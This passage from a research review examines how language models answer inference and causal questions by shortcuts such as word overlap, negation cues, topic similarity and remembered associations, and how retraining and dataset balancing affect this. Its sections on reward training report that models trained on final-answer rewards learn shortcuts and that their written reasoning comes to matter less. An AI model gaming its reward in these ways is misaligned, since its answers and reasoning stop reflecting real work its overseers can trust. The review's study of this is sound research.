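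Some recent open models have overall scores near 50% on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports between 49.9% and 57.1% for OPT and OLMo 2 models trained on 32 examples from SNLI, another inference dataset. OLMo 2 7B had barely learned the task, since it scored only 56.7% on SNLI, where guessing would give 50%. OPT 13B is more likely to be following the overlap rule, since it scored 82.9% on SNLI but 57.1% on HANS.

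A higher overall score doesn't always mean better inference either. Min and colleagues added diagrams of each sentence's meaning, written out as text, to GPT-4o's prompt. The model's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%, because the diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and the model answered "does not follow" more often.

Model size does seem to help. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better on HANS. All of them did poorly until the prompt included at least one solved example.

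### Cues that do not involve the premise

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, was used to test how well word overlap alone predicts the answers to ordinary inference questions. Overlap was measured as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A simple program labeled the pairs with the most overlap "follows", those in the middle "contradicts" and the rest "neither". Its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, was 57% on the unfiltered questions and 40% on a harder set chosen partly to reduce this cue.

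A model can do better than chance on MNLI without looking at the premise. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases of the hypotheses, and it scored 54.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Negation is the best-known cue. Crowd workers asked to contradict a premise often wrote "not", "no" or "never", so a model can use these words to guess that a hypothesis is a contradiction without reading the premise. The token cues in COPA's alternatives work the same way.

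Hypothesis-only cues, like those token cues, involve just one of the two sentences, so evidence that a model uses them does not show that it matches the sentences by topic.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that the odds of the answer being "contradicts" in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To test which such cues a model relies on, they had GPT-4o remove a cue from a sentence pair without changing how the two sentences relate, then measured whether the model became less likely to give the answer associated with that cue. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they identified and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used.

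### Deleting nouns and shuffling words

Researchers can also test for shortcuts by removing words that people need and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Without its nouns, the premise "A woman is playing a violin on a stage" becomes "A is playing a on a", and the hypothesis "The stage is empty" becomes "The is empty". A person can hardly tell how these fragments relate. In earlier experiments, Talman and others found that fine-tuned encoders still kept much of their accuracy on MNLI after such removals.

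In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments with eight large language models alongside the encoders. To compare systems that start from different scores, they calculated retention, the share of a system's above-chance performance that survives the change:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact sentences, s_pert is the score on changed ones, and c is the score from guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns. With three possible answers, c is 33.3%, so

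R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

Subtracting chance matters because even a model reduced to guessing would still have 38% of RoBERTa's original accuracy. Its retention would be zero.

Deleting words also pushes models toward one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, up from 52%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they had the model's score for each answer. They subtracted each answer's average score over all the pairs, then picked the answer with the highest adjusted score. The correction raises DeepSeek's retention from 22% to 49%.

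They compared MNLI with ANLI (Adversarial NLI), whose writers tried to produce hypotheses that would fool strong models. ANLI should therefore contain fewer cues for a model to use.

| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI retention without nouns (%) | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI retention without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
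| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the contrast comes from the datasets, not the models.

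Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had nearly as high a retention on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning models depend less on cues, because Grok answered only 400 questions per dataset and its scores were not corrected for favoring one answer. Without that correction, DeepSeek's retention would have been no higher on MNLI than on ANLI.

Models may lose more on ANLI partly because it has fewer cues and partly because its questions seem to depend more on particular details. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted numbers instead of nouns, the four open models kept at least 96% on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. Deleting nouns may likewise remove more of what a reader needs from an ANLI pair than from an MNLI pair.

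### What the remaining words reveal

Other changes to the sentences affect overlap and negation cues differently. The table gives the range of retention for the six models whose scores include the correction.

| Change | Word overlap | Negation cue | MNLI retention (%) | ANLI retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns deleted | Reduced | Kept | 47–70 | 14–29 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | Kept | Kept | 32–52 | 2–26 |
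| Only nouns and verbs left | Mostly kept | Lost | 30–38 | 8–25 |
| Premise deleted | Lost | Kept | 17–39 | 15–37 |

Shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change which words the two sentences share. A model that only counted shared words would therefore perform just as well on shuffled text, but these models lost about half or more of their performance on MNLI and most of it on ANLI. Some of the loss could come from the models handling scrambled text poorly, but word overlap alone isn't enough to produce their normal scores.

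Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also fine-tuned the encoders on STS-B, the human similarity ratings used to train the similarity program that Han and Wang ran on COPA. With shuffled words, RoBERTa kept 95% of its performance at judging similarity but only about 35% on RTE, a small inference dataset. BERT kept 97% and 60%. RTE's development set has just 277 pairs, so its figures are rough, but judging similarity seems to depend much less on word order than inference does.

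If models mainly match topics, they should also do well when given only nouns and verbs, since those words carry most of the topic. On MNLI, all six models performed worse with only nouns and verbs than with shuffled words or without nouns. Much of their remaining performance without nouns must therefore come from smaller words, such as "not".

Without the premise, models kept about as much of their above-chance performance on ANLI as on MNLI, which is surprising because ANLI has fewer cues. Many ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so a model may have learned in training whether the hypothesis is true. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a clear case of this in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, five models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes-or-no questions, even though a classifier that used only the questions'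 wording did no better than always giving the more common answer.

Like partial-input baselines, these tests show which information is enough for a right answer, but not whether a model uses that information when it has the whole pair.

### Memorization or shortcuts

A model might also succeed on damaged MNLI pairs because it saw the originals during pretraining. This is plausible, since MNLI has been online for years. If so, models should do better on damaged pairs whose original text was in their training data, and damage should reduce accuracy least on the datasets they saw most.

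Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from each dataset. They found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises, and for 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI. Models lose more on ANLI even though more of its premises appeared in the training data. Long hypotheses from either dataset were rare there, which suggests that the data contained few complete questions.

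They also compared the losses on pairs whose premises they had found with the losses on the rest, for four models, four datasets and five kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions. Similarly, in two models that Madaan and colleagues trained themselves, overlap with the training data hardly affected scores on intact questions.

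These checks would miss reworded copies of a dataset, and nobody outside the companies can search the training data of GPT-4o or most of the other models. But RoBERTa shows the same contrast between MNLI and ANLI, and it learned the task from MNLI's training pairs, not from the test questions.

To test the alternative, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided the MNLI questions into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy questions than on the hard ones without nouns, and 18.1 points less without the premise. With only nouns and verbs left, it lost more on the easy questions. One would expect this if the model had been using small words such as "not" and "never", because this is the only change tested that removes them.

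OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B behaved the same way, but the other models did not do so consistently. With the nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy questions. These results therefore don't rule out that some of the commercial models memorized MNLI or used cues that the simple classifier misses.

### New questions that no model had seen

The best evidence against memorization comes from 368 new questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and had two models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write hypotheses in two styles. One followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided the best-known hypothesis-only cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended answer. This left 168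 questions in MNLI's style, 148 that avoided the cues, and 52 that paired sentences from two versions of the same Wikipedia article.

| Measure | MNLI's style (%) | Without cues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions with a negation word | 39 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Models' accuracy on intact sentences | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| Retention without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
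| Retention with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight models, including Grok, kept more of their accuracy without nouns when the questions were in MNLI's style. They could not have memorized these questions, so the advantage must come from how the questions were written. The reversal in the last row, for the seven models tested that way, is evidence against the explanation that questions without cues are just harder to answer from fragments. If they were, models would have done worse on them after both kinds of deletion.

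The difference is small for some models, such as DeepSeek, which kept 53% without nouns on one style and 49% on the other. The eight results are not independent, because all the models answered the same questions. The hypotheses without cues tended to be longer, and most questions had only one human label. But the direction was the same for every model, and the two styles started from the same collection of premises, so a difference in subject matter is an unlikely explanation.

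On intact sentences, every model correctly answered between 93% and 98% of the questions without cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis stress that a model that can answer from cues may also be able to draw the inference. On MNLI, an answer counts as correct either way, so a high score there cannot show whether a model used cues or inference, and neither can a high score on damaged sentences.

Unlike HANS, the new questions were not designed to control for word overlap, so overlap between the two sentences could still have helped the models. But overlap alone is unlikely to explain scores above 90%, since the program that used it on SEA-NLI reached only 57%, even before the questions were filtered.

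## Training models not to use the shortcut

A model may match topics because it cannot learn causal relations or because its training did not require it to learn them. Retraining can help distinguish these explanations. If a small change in training makes a model rely less on the shortcut, without adding new causal knowledge, then the model could have learned causal relations all along. Han and Wang made such a change by keeping COPA's 500 training questions and changing only the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

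### A penalty for preferring an answer to the wrong question

In a typical COPA question, neither alternative answers the opposite question. Han and Wang therefore reasoned that a model should give both alternatives the same score when it is asked the opposite question.

For each training question, the program first scores the two alternatives as usual and computes the ordinary loss, L_CE. It then swaps the two sentences in each input and scores both alternatives again. These reversed scores are z₀ʳ and z₁ʳ. The new loss combines the ordinary loss with the squared difference between them:

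L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ (z₀ʳ − z₁ʳ)²

Han and Wang set λ to 0.01. Suppose again that the hammer scores 2.1 and the sock 0.4, so L_CE is 0.168, and that the reversed scores are 1.9 and 0.3. Their difference is 1.6, which gives

L = 0.99 × 0.168 + 0.01 × 1.6² ≈ 0.192

If training brings the reversed scores to 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty almost disappears and the loss falls to 0.166. The model still ranks the hammer first when asked for a cause.

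A weight of 0.01 may look too small to matter, but the ordinary loss shrinks toward zero as a model becomes more confident, while the penalty can keep growing. If a model ignores order, the gap d between its two scores is the same in both directions, and its loss is

0.99 ln(1 + e^−d) + 0.01 d²

This has a minimum of about 0.137, at d = 2.8. A model that uses order can bring its loss close to zero. Without the penalty, both models could do so, and nothing in ordinary training would favor one over the other.

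### What the penalty changed

The table shows each model's accuracy before and after Han and Wang added the penalty. The Hard questions are the 310 that RoBERTa could not reliably answer without the premise. The last column gives a lower bound on the share of BCOPA-CE triplets in which the model identified both the cause and the effect.

| Model | COPA (%) | Hard questions (%) | BCOPA-CE (%) | Triplets right both ways, at least (%) |
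|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.5 → 71.1 | 61.6 → 63.6 | 51.5 → 64.1 | 3.0 → 28.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3 → 87.7 | 83.1 → 84.5 | 73.0 → 83.9 | 46.0 → 67.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0 → 89.4 | 86.9 → 88.6 | 80.5 → 86.7 | 61.0 → 73.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6 → 92.2 | 88.6 → 89.7 | 72.3 → 86.3 | 44.6 → 72.6 |

The gains on BCOPA-CE are large and required no new training questions. About 450 questions could hardly have taught DeBERTa the direction of cause and effect in hundreds of unrelated events. It must have learned much of this in pretraining, and ordinary fine-tuning did not make it use that knowledge.

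Adding causal knowledge helped BERT slightly more on COPA than on BCOPA-CE. When Hosseini and colleagues gave BERT extra pretraining on GLUCOSE, its COPA score rose by 4.4 points, from 75.5% to 79.9%, and its BCOPA-CE score rose by 3.2. Han and Wang's penalty, by contrast, raised BERT's score by 1.6 points on COPA and 12.6 on BCOPA-CE. The comparison is rough because Hosseini and colleagues' models were not given the question type during fine-tuning.

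The gains on ordinary COPA are three to eight questions out of 500. Han and Wang also chose a new learning rate for each model when they added the penalty, doubling DeBERTa's, which may account for some of these small differences. They suggest that the gains on the Hard questions come from the models relying less on token cues. A word that raises an alternative's score in both orders also raises the penalty, so relying on that word helps the model less during training.

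It is less clear that the penalty reduced topic matching. In BCOPA-CE questions about causes, the wrong answer is an effect, so choosing it reverses cause and effect. The penalty directly trains the ability BCOPA-CE measures, because it trains models to score such reversed pairs no higher than unrelated ones. The higher scores show that this training worked on new sentences, but a model could learn this and still choose by topic whenever the direction of cause and effect doesn't matter.

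The premise-copy test would have been a more independent check. Han and Wang report that test and the random-question test only for models with ordinary training and models trained on Balanced COPA, not for models trained with the penalty. It is hard to predict how the penalty would affect scores for the copy. A premise followed by its copy is the same input in either order, so learning to use order gives a model no particular reason to score the copy lower.

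Han and Wang do give one example of the model answering for a better reason. With the penalty, DeBERTa correctly answered the BCOPA-CE question about the man's voice in the auditorium, which it had got wrong before. On the original COPA version of this question, hiding "microphone" now changed the answer's probability more than hiding any other word.

### Side effects of Balanced COPA

Balanced COPA adds a mirrored question to each original one, so words in the alternatives no longer predict the answer. Han and Wang found that training on it made most models more vulnerable to a third option that copies the premise. They measured this as accuracy with a random third option minus accuracy with the copy. The table also gives the share of originally right answers that became wrong when the copy was added, which does not depend on the random options.

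| Model | Extra loss with the copy (points) | Right answers lost to the copy (%) | BCOPA-CE (%) | Hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.6 → 50.3 | 83.3 → 81.4 | 51.5 → 51.1 | 61.6 → 69.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 16.6 → 19.9 | 22.7 → 24.7 | 73.0 → 69.2 | 83.1 → 87.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 14.7 → 25.2 | 18.3 → 30.4 | 80.5 → 71.4 | 86.9 → 88.0 |
| DeBERTa-large | 12.9 → 12.2 | 15.0 → 14.1 | 72.3 → 69.8 | 88.6 → 90.5 |

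The evidence is strong only for ALBERT, which got worse on every test of this kind. When Han and Wang randomized the question, ALBERT's accuracy originally fell by 41% of the amount expected of a model that used the question. After training on Balanced COPA, it fell by only 20% of that amount. RoBERTa's change is small. BERT's accuracy with the copy rose slightly, from 11.6% to 13.0%, and it got worse on the first measure only because its accuracy with random sentences rose more.

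Han and Wang suggest that the models learn similarity more easily because each pair of alternatives appears twice in Balanced COPA. The way the pairs differ may matter more, because a mirrored question keeps the original question type. A model can therefore often answer both versions by matching topics, regardless of sentence order, as with the bleached and patched shirt. This might also explain why ALBERT, which had been the best at using order, lost the most on BCOPA-CE.

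The amount of training is another possible cause, because Balanced COPA has twice as many questions as the original COPA. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* includes a control with only 500 balanced questions, but Han and Wang did not repeat it with the copied premise. Repeating it, and adding a control with 1,000 ordinary questions, could separate the effect of mirroring from the effect of more training.

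Similar side effects occur when developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a small Llama model for long answers. Its answers became shorter but overconfident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of examples can show whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted the model to another one. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed has enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend measuring other biases in the retrained model's own answers.

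Training may need far fewer balanced questions. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on 450 ordinary COPA questions and used 100 balanced ones to guide the training. After every few steps on ordinary questions, they measured the model's error on some balanced ones and used it to adjust the weights the model had started from. The model scored 92.6% on Easy questions and 89.7% on Hard ones, compared with 90.0% and 88.1% after ordinary training on all of Balanced COPA. A more direct attempt to make RoBERTa ignore cues in the alternatives reduced its scores to 70.0% and 56.5%. These results concern token cues, and the paper does not test whether the models matched topics.

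### The limits of balancing a dataset

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain why token cues are so common. They argue that in a good test of language understanding, no single word should predict the answer. They then imagine a writer who drafts examples without bias but discards a share r of those in which a certain word goes with a certain answer, and drafts a replacement each time. Among the examples with that word, the share with the favored answer is then

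1 / (2 − r)

When only one alternative in a COPA question contains the word "a", that alternative is correct 57.5% of the time. A writer who discarded 26% of the drafts in which "a" was in the wrong alternative would produce this figure. Collecting more questions from the same writer would make the bias easier to detect but would not reduce it. The deviation from 50% is 1.5 standard errors with COPA's 106 relevant questions, which could be chance, but it would be 4.9 with ten times as many. At least some of the cues in COPA are not due to chance, since RoBERTa used them to do better than guessing on the test questions.

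Editing existing examples can introduce new cues. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, the edited examples have no single-word cues if, for each word, the edits change the answer half the time. In one set of edited film reviews, every edit changed the answer, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals. Balanced COPA's edits also always change the answer, so the mirrored questions have the original cues in reverse. The cues cancel only because training uses the original and mirrored questions together.

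Their analysis also suggests that Balanced COPA lacks pairs of questions in which changing "cause" to "effect" changes the answer. A learner that favors simple rules will tend to give the same answer after a small change to a question unless its training examples show that the change matters, and the mirrored questions show this only for changes to the premise. BCOPA-CE has the cause/effect pairs, but Han and Wang used them only for testing.

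Balancing single words also leaves combinations of words unbalanced. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four short film reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, but a model can still memorize the pairs. If it learns that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Topic matching in COPA similarly depends on combinations, such as "toe" in the premise and "hammer" in the alternative.

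Balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn, and Schwartz and Stanovsky ask whether partial balancing could be useful. It is useful against COPA's topic shortcut. In BCOPA-CE, choosing by similarity alone does no better than guessing, but the direction of the causal link still determines the answer. Researchers could balance the data this way because they had already identified the shortcut.

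Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all such associations is desirable. People rely on typical associations when they have little context, such as expecting someone to be happy about a gift, and COPA explicitly asks for the more plausible alternative. Schwartz and Stanovsky propose giving examples richer context, letting models decline to answer, and replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a few examples. Using only a few examples does not reliably prevent the shortcut, since Yuan and colleagues found that three solved MNLI questions were enough to make Llama 2 70B behave much like BERT on HANS.

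### Rewarding only the final answer

Fine-tuning on COPA rewards a model for right answers, however it finds them. Developers of large language models often use reinforcement learning in the same way on questions with checkable answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue formally that this favors shortcuts. They divide what a model can learn from a question into a causal feature C, which is needed to work out the answer, and a shortcut feature S. They then make two main assumptions:

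- Once a model has S, learning C as well does not help it predict the reward on the training questions.
- S is much easier to learn than C.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training favors a model whose internal representation contains no information about C beyond what S provides. Their assumptions already imply most of this conclusion. The first makes reasoning useless for earning reward, and the second makes it harder to learn. They also assume that training tends to pick the easier of two equally rewarded solutions.

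The first assumption is false for topic matching on COPA, because answering by similarity alone gets a third of the questions wrong. It is much closer to true for causal direction, because COPA questions seldom require it and learning it would help a model very little. The argument therefore fits DeBERTa's large drop in score from COPA to BCOPA-CE better than it fits the idea that DeBERTa mainly matches topics.

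Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove nearly the opposite by starting from a different assumption. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct written reasoning and β the chance after faulty reasoning. They assume that α is greater than β. If a share p of the model's attempts contain correct reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average training signal for those attempts is

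(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

With α = 0.9, β = 0.6 and p = 0.3, the signal for correct reasoning is about +0.45, while the signal for faulty reasoning is −0.19. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common. If faulty reasoning also led to the right answer 90% of the time, both signals would be zero.

The two results are compatible because β depends on the questions. For a model that ignores direction, β could be close to 1 on COPA but only 0.5 on BCOPA-CE, so rewarding right answers would do much more to teach direction on BCOPA-CE. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes a claim similar to Chen and colleagues', but about next-word prediction. It argues that a correlation and the causal relation behind it can produce the same training signal. This too requires training text in which the two always lead to the same predictions. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) shows that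 even among correct lines of reasoning, standard methods favor the easy ones and can fail on hard questions as a result.

Chen and colleagues tested their argument on 472 mathematics problems, each with an ordinary version and a version that changed a rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. The shortcut was to use the familiar rule anyway. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with rewards for final answers, scored 79.2% on the ordinary problems and 43.6% on the changed ones. When trained with rewards for each correct step, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Rewarding correct steps clearly helped, but they do not report scores from before either kind of training, so the experiment can't show that rewarding final answers caused the reliance on familiar rules.

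In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards for right answers. Before and after training, they cut the model's written reasoning short at various points to see whether its answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. On tasks where the reasoning ended up having little effect, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. They then added a reward for reasoning that affected the answer and was clear enough for another model to follow. The reasoning improved in both respects, and accuracy stayed about the same.

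## Large language models on causal questions: similarity, renamed variables and missing information

Researchers can retrain an encoder or a small open model to see whether it stops using a shortcut, but they usually can't retrain the models behind chatbots. They can still look for patterns in those models' mistakes or change the questions. Three recent studies used these methods on causal questions. Each concluded that large language models do less causal reasoning than their scores suggest, but the studies found signs of different shortcuts.

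Suppose a question gives some percentages and asks whether smoking raises the chance of lung cancer. A model could say yes without working anything out in at least three ways:

- Topic similarity: smoking and lung cancer are closely related subjects. A model that answered this way would also say yes if asked whether lung cancer raises the chance of smoking.
- Remembered association: the training text often stated that smoking causes cancer. The model could then get the direction right, but it would ignore the percentages in the question.
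- Template pattern: in questions with this wording, the answer is usually yes when the second percentage is higher than the first. The model would then give the same answer whatever the question was about.

Only topic similarity is the shortcut that Han and Wang suspected in BERT.

### Similarity and explanations in school questions

*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) checks whether topic similarity influences models' answers to 3,008 school questions for grades 9 to 12. Each question asks the model whether a given reason explains a given assertion. In one mathematics question, the assertion is that if two angles form a linear pair and one is 70°, the other is 110°. The reason is that the angles of a linear pair always add up to 180°, which explains the assertion. In a biology question, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture, and the reason is that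 the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true and about the brain, but the reason doesn't explain the assertion.

Both statements are true in 1,895 of the questions, of which 1,177 are explanations and 718 are non-explanations. These questions are the useful ones here because a model can reject the others just by identifying a false statement.

Liu and colleagues score the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every answer is right and 0 when the answers are unrelated to the right ones:

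MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of explanations the model accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of non-explanations it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. None of the 21 open models tested, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, scored above 0.55 when both statements were true. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Explanations accepted (%) | Non-explanations rejected (%) | MCC |
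|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 87 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 64 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87 | 66 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 76 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 14B | 78 | 78 | 0.55 |

Larger models may accept more non-explanations because they have a stronger general tendency to accept, which can have causes unrelated to similarity. Liu and colleagues think the reason is that larger models are more sensitive to similarity, but their figures fit either account. The smallest Llama model accepted 12% of the explanations and 13% of the non-explanations, so it rejected most of both and did not distinguish between them. The largest accepted 85% and 36%, so it distinguished between them much better but also accepted more of both.

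A more direct test compares the similarity of the pairs that a model accepted with that of the pairs it rejected. For Phi-4 14B, the average similarity between assertion and reason was:

| | Phi-4 accepts | Phi-4 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reason explains the assertion | 0.590 (1,048 pairs) | 0.553 (129 pairs) |
| Reason does not explain it | 0.571 (238 pairs) | 0.547 (480 pairs) |

Similarity seems to affect Phi-4's answers but determine few of them, although Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on it. The non-explanations that Phi-4 wrongly accepted were more similar on average than those it rightly rejected, but only by 0.024, or about 0.3 standard deviations. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a wrongly accepted pair would be more similar than a rightly rejected one 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The same figures imply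 that Phi-4 would accept about 27% of non-explanations with a similarity one standard deviation below average and about 40% of those one standard deviation above.

Similarity is also partly legitimate evidence, because true explanations in these questions have an average similarity of about 0.586, compared with about 0.555 for non-explanations. A perfect model would therefore accept pairs that were more similar, on average, than those it rejected, whereas Liu and colleagues expect an unbiased model to show similar averages in all four groups.

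A program that used similarity alone, accepting every pair with a score above 0.570 (halfway between these two averages), would be right about 58% of the time on both kinds of question. Its MCC would be about 0.15, far below Phi-4's, so most of Phi-4's ability to recognise explanations must come from something other than similarity. On COPA, by contrast, the similarity program scored nearly as high as Han and Wang's BERT.

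The paper's statistical tests add less evidence than they seem to. Liu and colleagues ran them on artificial data built to match Phi-4's averages, not on the actual pairs. The differences are still unlikely to be due to chance, since the published averages and counts give t-values of 3.8 for the non-explanations and 5.4 for the explanations. Liu and colleagues also state that similarity explains about 10% of the variance in errors, but the formula behind that figure also included whether the reason was a true explanation. Phi-4 was wrong on 33% of the non-explanations and 11% of the explanations, and by the usual definition of the statistic, this difference alone accounts for about 7 of the 10 percentage points.

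The counts for Phi-4 don't match its main results either. They imply that it accepted 89% of the explanations and rejected 67% of the non-explanations, but the main results give 78% for both. The similarity figures may therefore come from a different run. Qwen3 14B's counts do match, and its pattern is a little stronger. The non-explanations it wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, compared with 0.547 for those it rightly rejected, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

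Even this difference might not come from matching topics. If the biology question had offered another fact about the cerebellum as the reason, the two statements would have been more similar, but a student might have found it harder to see that one didn't explain the other. Liu and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell how much of the effect arises because the more similar questions are harder for people too. They also don't name their measure of similarity.

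### Replacing the names of variables

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test formal causal reasoning separately from everyday knowledge. CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions from templates. A typical question contains a description of which variables affect which, some probabilities, and a query that a reader can answer from them. The questions have three levels, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causation. Association questions are about how variables go together, such as whether an alarm is more likely to ring on days when someone drinks coffee. The other two levels, which METER also covers, are interventions, such as making people drink coffee, and counterfactuals.

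In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced variable names with placeholders, so "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2. The causal graph, the probabilities and the right answer stayed the same. Renaming should therefore make a model do worse if it relied on what it remembered about smoking and cancer, but not if it reasoned from the information in the question.

They tried this on five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 questions at each level:

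| Level | Original names (%) | Placeholders (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |

Nine larger models, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters, lost an average of 6.7 points on the intervention questions. Only Hermes 3 405B did not lose accuracy.

Yu and Zhou argue that placeholders don't simply make questions harder, since accuracy on the association questions didn't fall. But the models scored 50.8% on those questions with the original names, no better than guessing, so making the questions harder wouldn't have lowered their accuracy.

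Their other control has the same weakness. CLadder includes questions with made-up words in place of ordinary names, and replacing these words with placeholders changed the average score on intervention questions by only 0.04 points. If placeholders themselves confused the models, scores should have fallen here too. But one of the five models answered no to every one of these questions, another answered yes to 92% of them, and the other three scored close to chance. The models did too poorly on these questions for the control to show whether placeholders confused them.

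Some of the renamed questions are confusing. In one, 71% of patients who were not assigned a drug treatment have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients who were assigned the treatment, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister. The question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Because "having" was on the list of variable names, the renamed version reads, "Will X3 a sister increase the chance of low X2?"

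The right answer is no, and a reader can calculate it. If the treatment affects cholesterol only through its strange effect on sisters, the effect of having a sister is

(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

so a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 points. But anyone who knows that sisters have no influence on cholesterol would also say no, without using the numbers. Qwen2.5 14B said no to the original question with 98.8% confidence and yes to the renamed one with 54.7%. Yu and Zhou suggest that it had relied on how implausible the link was. The garbled wording could also have contributed.

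The differences between questions give some support to the idea that the models rely on remembered associations. The drop with placeholders was largest, at 10.7 points, for questions that ask directly about the average effect of one variable on another, which is how people usually state causal claims. By subject, the drop was 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, while on questions about water the models did 8.8 points better with placeholders. Yu and Zhou attribute these differences to the strength of people's causal beliefs about each subject, but they did not measure those beliefs, and questions about candles and penguins had among the largest drops, at 18.5 points.

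Topic similarity is a less likely explanation for these results. CLadder includes questions about both increases and decreases, and coffee and an alarm are equally close in topic whether the question is about coffee raising or lowering the chance that the alarm rings. To do better than guessing, a model needs some idea of the direction of the effect, which it could have learned from text about the subject.

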